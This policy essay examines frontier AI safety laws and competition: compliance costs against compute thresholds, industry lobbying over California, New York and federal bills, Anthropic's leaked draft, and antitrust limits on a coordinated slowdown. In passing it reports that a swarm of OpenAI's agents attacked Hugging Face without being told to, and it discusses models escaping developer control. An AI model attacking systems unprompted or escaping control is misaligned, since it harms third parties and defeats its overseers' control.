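A fixed compliance cost of $5 million is half of a $10 million training budget but 0.5 percent of a $1 billion one. Critics of safety rules often make this comparison without considering whether the company with the smaller budget would have to pay, which depends on the rules' threshold.

Training a model that crosses California's threshold would cost roughly $140 million in chip rental, and crossing the European threshold would cost about $14 million. These estimates assume that a chip rents for $2 an hour and that a training run achieves 40 percent of the roughly 10^15 operations a second that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform. At that rate, the 10^26 operations in California's threshold take about 70 million chip-hours.

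| Training budget | $5 million as a share | Over the EU threshold? | Over the California threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | No | No |
| $14 million | 36% | Just | No |
| $100 million | 5% | Yes | No |
| $140 million | 3.6% | Yes | Just |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |

So the 50 percent case doesn't arise under any of these laws. The closest real case is a small developer just above the European threshold, which could spend more than a third as much on compliance as on training. The EU could largely solve this by adding a revenue test, but this would exempt some models that it considers a systemic risk.

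In California, the company most exposed is one with a frontier model and revenue just above $500 million. A $5 million compliance cost is 1 percent of its sales, against 0.05 percent for a competitor with sales of $10 billion. If the smaller company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $25 million in sales to cover the cost. A company that doubles its revenue every year gains that much in less than four weeks, but the cost is much harder to absorb for one that has stopped growing.

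A revenue test can also be too generous. A laboratory that had raised $3 billion from investors but sold nothing could train an enormous model and still be in California's lower tier. That is hardly a barrier to entry, but it leaves a well-funded developer with no duty to write a safety plan.

### When training gets cheaper

A fixed compute threshold covers more companies as computation gets cheaper. If the price falls by 30 percent a year, a training run that costs $140 million today will cost about $34 million in four years, and the same $5 million compliance cost will rise from 3.6 to 15 percent of the cost of the run. But better training methods can let developers build dangerous models without reaching the threshold. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom justified his veto of SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, by warning that smaller models might prove just as dangerous as the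 ones it covered.

Legislators anticipated some of this. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The European AI Office can designate a model directly, which is faster but gives officials more room to favour one company over another.

The revenue test already deals with the first problem, because a start-up that could afford 10^26 operations in four years' time but had sales of only $20 million would still have only the light duties. The test does not address dangerous models below the compute threshold.

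A Michigan bill that CSIS describes would instead cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computation for one model and more than $100 million on all its models in the past year. It would cover a cheap but capable model from a large laboratory, apparently by design, since DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model for about $6 million after much more expensive preparatory work. It would not cover a start-up that spent $20 million in total.

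Ball and Ramakrishnan go further with what they call entity-based regulation. They would cover a company because of what it is, for instance because it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and would then look at how it manages risk across all its models. A small model like o1-mini would no longer escape when a giant developer made it, and the rich laboratory with no sales would be covered too. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, as Ziosi and colleagues note. OpenAI would be among the first companies covered.)

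A spending test is the most attractive design for competition, because a challenger with a modest budget stays exempt however cheap computation becomes. Its weakness is that it also exempts a small company that builds a dangerous model. If cheap training makes such companies common, a regulator will need another way to cover them. A power to designate individual models, as in the EU, would work well alongside the spending test.

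### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight developers cannot monitor, repair or withdraw copies of a model that other people run, so a law requiring any of these would in effect ban open release. SB 1047 came close to this, because it would have required developers to be able to shut down their models fully. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. SB 53 requires nothing that open-weight developers cannot do. They have to publish the same reports as other developers, because publishing weights counts as releasing the model, and they have to describe how they protect weights from theft only while those weights are unreleased.

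SB 53 is easier on open-weight developers in one respect. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and open-weight developers have little way of discovering incidents on other people's computers. An open-weight developer will therefore probably report less than a closed competitor whose model causes the same harm, leaving the public less informed about models that can't be withdrawn once released.

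Liability under the SAFE AI Act could be a much bigger problem. Suppose a flaw gives a model a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, an expected cost of $1 million a year. A closed developer can end its exposure by fixing the flaw after the first warning, but an open-weight developer remains exposed for as long as people keep running old copies. If the original developer is also liable for versions that other people have altered, few companies could afford to release a powerful open-weight model, and their customers would have to go back to the closed incumbents.

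Supporters of strict rules can reply that the checks should come earlier. Before release, a developer can strip out its model's safeguards, as an attacker would, and test what the model can do without them. It can also offer the model through its own servers for a few months and publish the weights only if nothing serious goes wrong. These steps take some time and money, but a small developer can manage them.

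Some open-weight models would fail such a test while closed models with the same abilities passed. This would hurt open-weight entrants, but it would be fair if their models really were more dangerous, because a closed developer can correct a mistake. The regulator would have to show the danger by testing each model. A general presumption that open weights are unsafe would protect incumbents from competition even if it didn't make anyone safer.

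### Waiting for approval

If the 20 business days in the EU Code delayed a launch by a full month, a laboratory that spends $20 million a month and has no other product would lose four times the $5 million for compliance. A three-month licensing review would cost it $60 million, not counting customers lost to competitors in the meantime.

Outside testing delays a launch only if it happens after all the other preparation is done. Evaluators can usually work while the developer is finishing its own tests, in which case 20 days of access might add no delay. Overlapping the tests is harder under a licence, because the regulator needs to see the final model.

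The length of the wait also depends on the regulator's staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that an approval requirement is effective only if CAISI, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can keep pace with every frontier release. It adds that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Government testing might also be fairer to entrants, since a start-up would not have to outbid Google for an assessor's time.

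A legal deadline would help too. Congress could require a decision within 30 days and treat a missed deadline as approval, though an understaffed agency would then let dangerous models through. Congress could also give an applicant's first model priority over an incumbent's latest upgrade.

A launch can be delayed even without a licensing law. CSIS notes that on 12 June 2026 the government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A company can plan for a published review period much more easily than for an order like that.

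AI may reduce the cost of compliance work. Models can already draft reports, run standard tests and search logs for incidents. If this cut the annual cost of compliance from $5 million to $1 million, that cost would fall from 3.6 to 0.7 percent of the cost of a $140 million training run. Legislators could postpone a duty until software could perform it below a stated price. Entrants would gain most, because they have the fewest compliance staff, as long as they could buy the tools from someone other than their main competitors. Automation is less useful where an assessment must be independent, since a developer can't reliably use its own model to assess whether that model is safe.

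### Compared with the price of chips

To finish a run of 10^26 operations in three months, a developer needs about 32,000 chips. Buying them at $30,000 each would cost nearly $1 billion, and renting them would cost the $140 million calculated above. The developer must also pay for researchers, data and failed experiments. Another $5 million will not usually deter an investor who can pay for all that, so the present American laws are probably not what keeps new companies away from the frontier.

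A licence is different, because months of delay cost about as much as the training run itself. Compliance could also become a larger share of the cost of entry if training became much cheaper while the rules stayed the same. At a tenth of today's price, 10^26 operations would cost $14 million, and a $5 million duty that applied regardless of revenue would then be one of the largest costs of entering the market.

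## Which companies and groups have backed or fought AI safety bills

In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a law creating an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. The agency could take the licence away from a company that broke its safety rules. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, endorsed licensing the same month. This is the clearest case of a leading AI company asking for a barrier to entry, because OpenAI then had the most capable model on sale and anyone hoping to match it would have needed the agency's permission.

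Altman did want small developers left alone. Within days he wrote that rules should apply only above a capability threshold and that regulatory capture was bad. Such a threshold would have spared most start-ups, but not one about to catch up with GPT-4, the sort of competitor an incumbent worries about.

A Senate subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, counts 21 witnesses, overwhelmingly from the technology industry. They did not all agree on how to regulate AI. IBM's witness, who testified alongside Altman, opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

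Advocates of open models quickly accused the leading AI companies of regulatory capture. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, called some AI executives "bootleggers" in a June 2023 essay, using Yandle's term for people who support regulation because they profit from it. That October Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying to capture regulation of the industry. Meta was publishing its models' weights at the time, so it stood to lose from a licensing requirement, as did the start-ups Andreessen's firm backed.

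Before Altman called for licensing, OpenAI had quietly lobbied for lighter rules. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Several companies had caught up with OpenAI by then, and a licence would have slowed OpenAI along with them. His reversal is consistent with a failed attempt to exclude rivals, but also with Altman simply changing his mind.

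### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 made companies take sides on specific legislation. Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them. It passed the state Senate nearly unopposed. Companies whose leaders had spoken of the need for regulation then attacked the bill, in what The Nation (2024) called a "mask-off moment".

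*Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (The Markup, 2024) reports that SB 1047 drew more disdain from big technology companies, founders and investors than any other California AI bill that year. Meta wrote to legislators that the bill would deter innovation in the state, and Google objected too. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier models instead. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI, then about a year old, intended to train models large enough for the bill to cover.

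Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* listed Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations among the bill's opponents, and quoted one critic who called the bill "a play for regulatory capture" by big companies. Chamber of Progress is itself an industry group whose corporate partners have included Google and Amazon. Google's support for a group that opposed the bill weakens the claim that the bill was meant to protect Google.

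Critics of SB 1047 had a better point about its shutdown requirement, which open-weight developers could not have met. But most incumbents fought the bill even though it might have excluded those developers.

The bill's sponsors were mostly safety groups, including Encode Justice, a youth organisation now called Encode. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in an account from the supporters' side, describes another sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, as a progressive non-profit that wanted the benefits of AI shared more broadly. The group contributed CalCompute, a plan for a state-owned computing cluster that academics and others could use without raising venture capital. Including a plan to give outsiders cheap computing suggests that the bill wasn't meant to keep them out.

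Anthropic first said it would support the bill only with amendments. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Wiener revised the bill partly on the company's input, dropping a planned government oversight body. Legislators also removed the attorney general's power to sue over careless safety practices before a catastrophe, another change Anthropic had requested. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

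Amodei gave a fuller account in a December 2026 post on X, according to the Chinese financial news report *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (华尔街见闻, 2026). He wrote that he had personally drafted several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor's team, written most of the letter proposing amendments, and called the governor. He had thought a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive, because the others all hated the bill.

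The company privately shaped the bill in detail, and its role deserves the scrutiny that Mattel's laboratories got. But the amendments reduced the bill's burden on everyone it covered. An incumbent trying to raise its rivals' costs would have kept the oversight body and asked for it to cover smaller companies.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and federal override

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which required much less. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, and KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so, while large business and technology groups remained opposed. That August, OpenAI had written to Newsom asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Code of Practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI already had a testing agreement, but a new laboratory would have had to obtain one first, so the proposal would have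 slightly favoured incumbents even though OpenAI was seeking less regulation.

In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said publicly that he worried New York's RAISE Act was too broad and might endanger smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, replied that it did not apply to such companies. The governor signed the bill that December after securing changes to bring it close to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it, while Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed.

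The companies disagree more sharply over whether federal law should override, or "preempt", state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google both asked the White House for national rules that would preempt state laws. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that year but rejected it after governors, attorneys general and state lawmakers objected. A later attempt to add preemption to defence legislation also failed.

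Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In June 2026 it urged Congress not to block state laws unless it also passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). The draft that became the FRONTIER Act, released the same month, proposed a trade of this kind, combining duties for large developers with a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

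Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws say that fifty different laws would hurt small companies most. They may well be right about privacy or hiring rules, but the argument is weak so far for frontier rules, because California and New York exempt small companies from nearly all the requirements. A single national frontier rule would mainly benefit the companies those state laws cover.

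### Audits in Massachusetts

In 2026 the dispute moved to outside evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out of the lobbying campaign against the Illinois audits, and Amodei later claimed that Anthropic had played a key part in getting that law passed. The two companies then disagreed over a Massachusetts proposal that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months. The state Senate passed the proposal as part of a larger economic development bill.

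PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, citing a report by *The Information*, says that Anthropic supported the language alongside the safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project, while OpenAI and Google opposed it. OpenAI's executives warned legislators against "fragmented oversight" and told them to consider annual audits on the Illinois model instead. OpenAI had not fought that requirement in Illinois, and now preferred it to a heavier one. It may have accepted mild rules to avoid strict ones, or it may have thought annual audits were enough.

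| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Meta | Andreessen Horowitz | Safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Sought amendments, then cautiously in favour | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Sponsored it |
| SB 53 | Supported | Wanted federal or European compliance to count instead | Their trade groups opposed | Critical | Sponsored it |
| RAISE Act | Worried about its breadth, welcomed the final version | Welcomed the final version | Their trade groups opposed | Opposed | Supported |
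| Federal override | Only with a strong federal law | In favour | In favour | In favour | Opposed without strong federal rules |
| Massachusetts evaluations | Supported | Opposed | Google opposed | – | Supported |

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic's reputation as the company that wants strict rules suffered in October 2026. On October 16, *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal safety bill that Anthropic's representatives had been showing to lawmakers. *Politico* cited three people who knew of the effort, and Anthropic confirmed the draft was genuine.

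The bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was both foreseeable and imminent, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The risk would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

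The damage figures come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the disasters a company has to plan for, whereas the draft used them to limit when the government could act. "Imminent" is the hardest part of the test to meet. A model with a one in ten chance of helping somebody build a biological weapon within two years poses a foreseeable risk, but a judge might not call it imminent. An attack like the one that OpenAI's agents made on the AI platform Hugging Face earlier in 2026 would not meet the test unless it threatened losses or casualties on the scale of the damage figures.

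Even when a risk met the test, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block the model, making its own detailed case separate from anything an evaluator had reported. Hashim notes that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model might do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the draft didn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale.

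Developers would have chosen and paid their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have had 72 hours to report it to the department. Evaluators would have had to register, but they could have certified their own competence, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before 2008, when banks that issued mortgage bonds could shop around for a favourable rating.

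The draft's effect on stronger rules angered safety advocates most. It would have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including the Illinois audits that Amodei was proud of. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act would not do. The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so only another act of Congress could have tightened the rules. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make it even harder for a court to stop a dangerous model.

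Hashim liked some provisions, including those for protecting models from theft and for dealing with containment failures and automated AI research, which the FRONTIER Act handled less well. But a company could have complied with all of them and still released a model that its own evaluator thought dangerous, unless the department won in court.

### How Anthropic replied

Anthropic first responded by defending the draft bill. A spokesperson said it represented the company's published proposals and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

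Within days Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces Cimino's statement and argues with it point by point. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas written as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic would like in law. He promised to rewrite the language on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down its models. He was also open to changing the damage thresholds.

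He defended the role of the courts, arguing that a government might abuse the substantial power to halt a model. He said judges should apply a meaningful standard, but one low enough for the government to use the power in an emergency, and compared this to the law on urgent workplace dangers. He added that the government would keep its national security powers and export controls, so the draft's ban on other officials suspending a model would have been narrower than it sounded.

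Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because a workplace hazard is an ordinary danger, while a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. He also thought the government already did this, but badly, as with its June export control directive against two of Anthropic's models.

That episode helps explain the court requirement. Mowshowitz and Hashim both read the draft as coming from a company that feared arbitrary enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. The fear was reasonable, but the remedy was one-sided. A bill could let the department suspend a model for ten days and require the department to justify the suspension in court within that time. This would guard against abuse without leaving the model on sale during the dispute.

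In his December post, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the company's framework to be put into legislative language, and that the text was an attempt to do so. He said it was not even a first draft of a complete bill. He took responsibility for two mistakes: packaging the text so that it looked complete and making the override too broad. He also said he had never read the text. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports his view that the team had gone beyond its intended task.

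This is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's October statement, which presented the draft as policy that Congress should act on, or with the framework itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the June version, in which governments could block or deter models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", with penalties tied to worldwide revenue. Between June and October, the threshold changed from a significant risk to an imminent one. The change may have been careless, but it could still become law.

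### Too weak or too heavy

Critics of SB 1047 and critics of the leaked draft both accused AI companies of writing rules for their own benefit. Andreessen feared that only rich companies could meet the rules, while Bullock and Calvin feared the rules would be so weak that rich companies would not have to change anything.

The draft would have done little to keep new companies out. Self-certified evaluators are cheap, and a start-up with a single model needs a judge's protection from an arbitrary ban more than Anthropic does. A weak rule would put people outside the industry at more risk. It can still help incumbents, because overriding state laws removes the stricter ones and gives legislators a reason to say that they have dealt with the problem.

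Amodei's post was a reply to Bullock, who had written that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about safety laws and should now be judged by what they did. Many of the replies accused Amodei of the opposite, pushing strict rules to suppress open-source competitors. 华尔街见闻 counted nearly 1.9 million views of the post.

Amodei also listed the measures Anthropic would support from then on. According to a Chinese translation of his post in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), they include internal risk assessments, compulsory tests and audits, employee-like access for evaluators, waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI, and a power to delay releases on safety grounds. Federal law would mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

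The waiting periods are the most interesting of these for competition. They would restrain Anthropic, one of the few companies able to automate much of its own research, but also a laggard hoping to catch up by the same method, so the gap between them might not change. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside the company.

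It is uncertain whether Anthropic will act on the list. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that insiders saw a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. In October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a *Punchbowl* report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. The delay alone is poor evidence of motive, because a company could hold up a bill for being too weak as easily as for being too strong.

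### Money in elections

Political donations are better evidence of priorities than statements because they cost more. The biggest AI fund favoring lighter regulation is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its founding backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, and Joe Lonsdale, the Anthropic investor who warned that safety rules could produce an oligopoly. Its first target was Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress.

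Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (February 2026). At the time, Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026. *The New York Times* reported the same month that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

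Leading the Future's budget was more than six times Anthropic's gift to Public First, but the budget was only a plan and Public First has other donors. Still, if the leading companies were jointly funding a push for strict regulation, most of the money should be on Public First's side. OpenAI's position is difficult to describe as a single one, because the company welcomes the RAISE Act while its president, Brockman, helps finance the campaign against the Act's author. Brockman gave as an individual, however, and OpenAI does not have to share his politics.

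### Studies of industry influence

Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence what governments discuss. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. Seventeen interviews can't show how often these methods work, but the experts, when asked about capture, mostly described rules that are too weak.

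Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies use safety techniques, such as model evaluations and alignment training, to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. A company can tell a legislator that it already tests its models, that testing is a young science, and that the law should leave the details to the people doing it. These claims may all be true. Yew and Judge reason from examples and do not measure how often legislators are persuaded, but the leaked draft fits their account well because it required evaluations and left evaluators to certify themselves.

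The largest of these studies, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined comments on AI that organisations and individuals sent to US agencies at the agencies' request. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposals from ten federal agencies, removed the shortest and those from mass campaigns, and analysed the remaining 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked samples by hand.

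Researchers looked for "information capture", in which companies overwhelm a regulator with technical material that nobody else can match. Businesses supplied less of this material than other organizations did. Comments of the same length from governments, universities, trade associations and civil society groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did.

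Businesses were also not reliably more or less likely than other groups to cite themselves, which they did in about half of their comments. Thirty-eight commenters accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5 percent for universities. Tran and colleagues treat that as a lead for further study.

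Tran and colleagues also suspect that companies and their trade associations divide the work, with a company sending a short, informal comment while its association makes the legal case. Trade associations cited laws and government documents far more often than their member companies did. The study measures what people sent to regulators, not what regulators did with it. Tran and colleagues say that companies have a big advantage in the media, in lobbying and in testimony to Congress. Comments to federal agencies also played no part in the decision on SB 1047, which legislators and a governor made partly through private letters and telephone calls.

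### Three explanations

If incumbents wanted heavy rules in order to exclude rivals, they should ask for low thresholds and resist exemptions for small companies. Altman's licensing proposal is the best evidence of this, but even then he wanted an exemption for small companies. Anthropic's framework would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. According to The Next Web, that means Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. EconoTimes reports that David Sacks, a venture investor who has advised the White House on AI, warned that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more heavily. His concern would be sound for a threshold based on computation alone, but a start-up would have to grow enormously before Anthropic's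 proposal applied to it.

A narrower version of the exclusion theory is harder to dismiss, because a rule can hurt open-weight models without mentioning them. Anthropic sells closed models and loses business to cheap open ones, so it would gain from a strict blocking power whatever its reasons for wanting one. But its leaked draft made blocking very difficult, which makes it less likely that the company was targeting open-weight competitors.

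If incumbents instead want light rules to forestall heavier ones, they should oppose strict bills, accept diluted ones, and favour a weak federal law that overrides the states. OpenAI's record since 2024 closely matches this pattern. It opposed SB 1047, welcomed the RAISE Act once it resembled California's law, and proposed annual audits instead of more frequent ones. Google and Meta have mostly just opposed bills. On its own, the leaked draft would suggest that Anthropic fits the pattern too. But a company trying to forestall strict rules would not have lobbied Massachusetts for evaluations every four months, as Anthropic did, or pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana, as Amodei says it did.

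The companies' interests plainly diverge, but that could explain any disagreement, so the explanation is useful only if it predicts who will support what. One plausible prediction is that a company supports duties it already performs and opposes those it doesn't. Anthropic published a safety policy earlier than most of its competitors and sells to businesses that care about reliability, so a law requiring such policies would add little to its costs and make others catch up. The rivals facing the largest cost increases would then be other giants, such as Meta and xAI, not start-ups that the law exempts.

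Altruism would produce much the same pattern, so the most useful evidence is a case where a company backs a rule that would seriously harm its own business, such as a compulsory wait before using AI to improve AI. If Anthropic fights for that rule in a bill, that will be strong evidence against the theory that it only supports what it already does. If it drops the idea during negotiations, Bullock will have been right to discount the company's statements.

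The policy analyst Dean Ball has claimed that technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers to entry. The votes and letters on AI mostly support his claim, and the main exception is the 2023 licensing proposal. There are others outside AI. In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg suggested to Congress that platforms should keep their legal immunity for users' posts only if they had adequate systems for finding unlawful content. Facebook had already spent billions on such systems, though Zuckerberg proposed adjusting the requirement to a platform's size.

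A barrier can also arise without anyone asking for it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that fixed thresholds will eventually reach smaller firms. A law that incumbents opposed when it passed could therefore protect them ten years later.

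## Companies writing safety standards together, and competition law

AI companies can also agree on safety rules among themselves, without a legislature. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that the leading laboratories slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company behind the chatbot Grok, publicly approved. Within a week, paying users had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally restricting competition.

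### Why rivals might need to agree

Suppose two laboratories with equally good models each earn 100 a month. Both have a better model ready and could spend three more months testing it. If one waits and the other launches, customers worth 30 a month switch to the one that launched. If both wait, neither loses customers. Each might therefore accept the delay if the other did, but not alone.

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, gives two examples of this pressure. Anthropic abandoned a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and OpenAI shortened its testing before release. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged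 "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The pressure is real, because a laboratory that falls behind can lose its customers and then the investors who pay for its next model, but it also gives companies a convenient excuse for their own choices.

The same agreement would make customers wait three months for the better model, and perhaps for a price cut that its launch would have forced. The laboratories might profit from the delay even if the extra testing finds nothing. If each would otherwise have spent 60 on an extra training run just to keep up with the other, each saves 60 by skipping it.

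The agreement also fails if a third laboratory launches anyway, so the members will want to bind that laboratory or keep it off the market. This may be sensible, because a careless outsider could cause the accident that the others waited to prevent. But a cartel also needs to control outsiders, since holding back supply doesn't work while an outsider is free to expand.

### What American antitrust law forbids

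Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own does not violate Section 1. Judges automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They assess most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it.

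Greater safety doesn't count as a benefit to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Court replied that the society should take that argument to Congress, because the Sherman Act rests on the premise that competition serves the public.

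An agreement to slow down has the same weakness. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive "a race to the bottom", which amounts to arguing that competition makes AI more dangerous. He may be right, but under the engineers ruling he would have to make that argument to Congress rather than to a court.

Joint testing standards are easier to defend than agreements on when to launch. If several laboratories agree on how to test whether a model can help someone make a virus, customers can compare their models more easily, and each laboratory still decides when to launch. An agreement that nobody will launch before March has no such benefit. Courts are much less tolerant when competitors corrupt the standard-setting process, and they held both Allied Tube and the ASME liable in such cases. A 2004 law protects standards bodies, but not the companies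 that take part, from triple damages if the bodies notify the government and have open, balanced procedures that include appeals.

Competitors are also allowed to lobby together for a law, and if Congress orders every company to wait, they don't need an agreement among themselves. Informal approval from officials would not excuse such an agreement. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to raise prices by saying that officials had tacitly approved it.

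Six AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". If the signatories later agreed on release dates, the president's approval would not protect them from competition law.

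Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that states can let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaching federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court grants immunity only if the state has a clear policy of permitting the conduct and actively supervises the companies. North Carolina's dental board, a state agency controlled by practising dentists, failed this test in 2015. It had ordered cheaper competitors who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth, and it had no immunity because no independent official had reviewed those orders.

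### The request for a waiver

In his 12 September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing progress did not mean halting training.

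Anthropic could take the first step alone, but an agreement among laboratories to limit progress would raise antitrust problems. According to Huamani, Amodei wanted the US government to mediate between the laboratories or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He added that the government would not need to take part in those conversations. This is the weakest part of the request, because competitors with a waiver and no official present could move from discussing safety tests to discussing launch dates without anyone noticing.

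He also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Coordination is meant to let companies be cautious without losing business, but cartel members also coordinate so that they can compete less without losing customers to one another.

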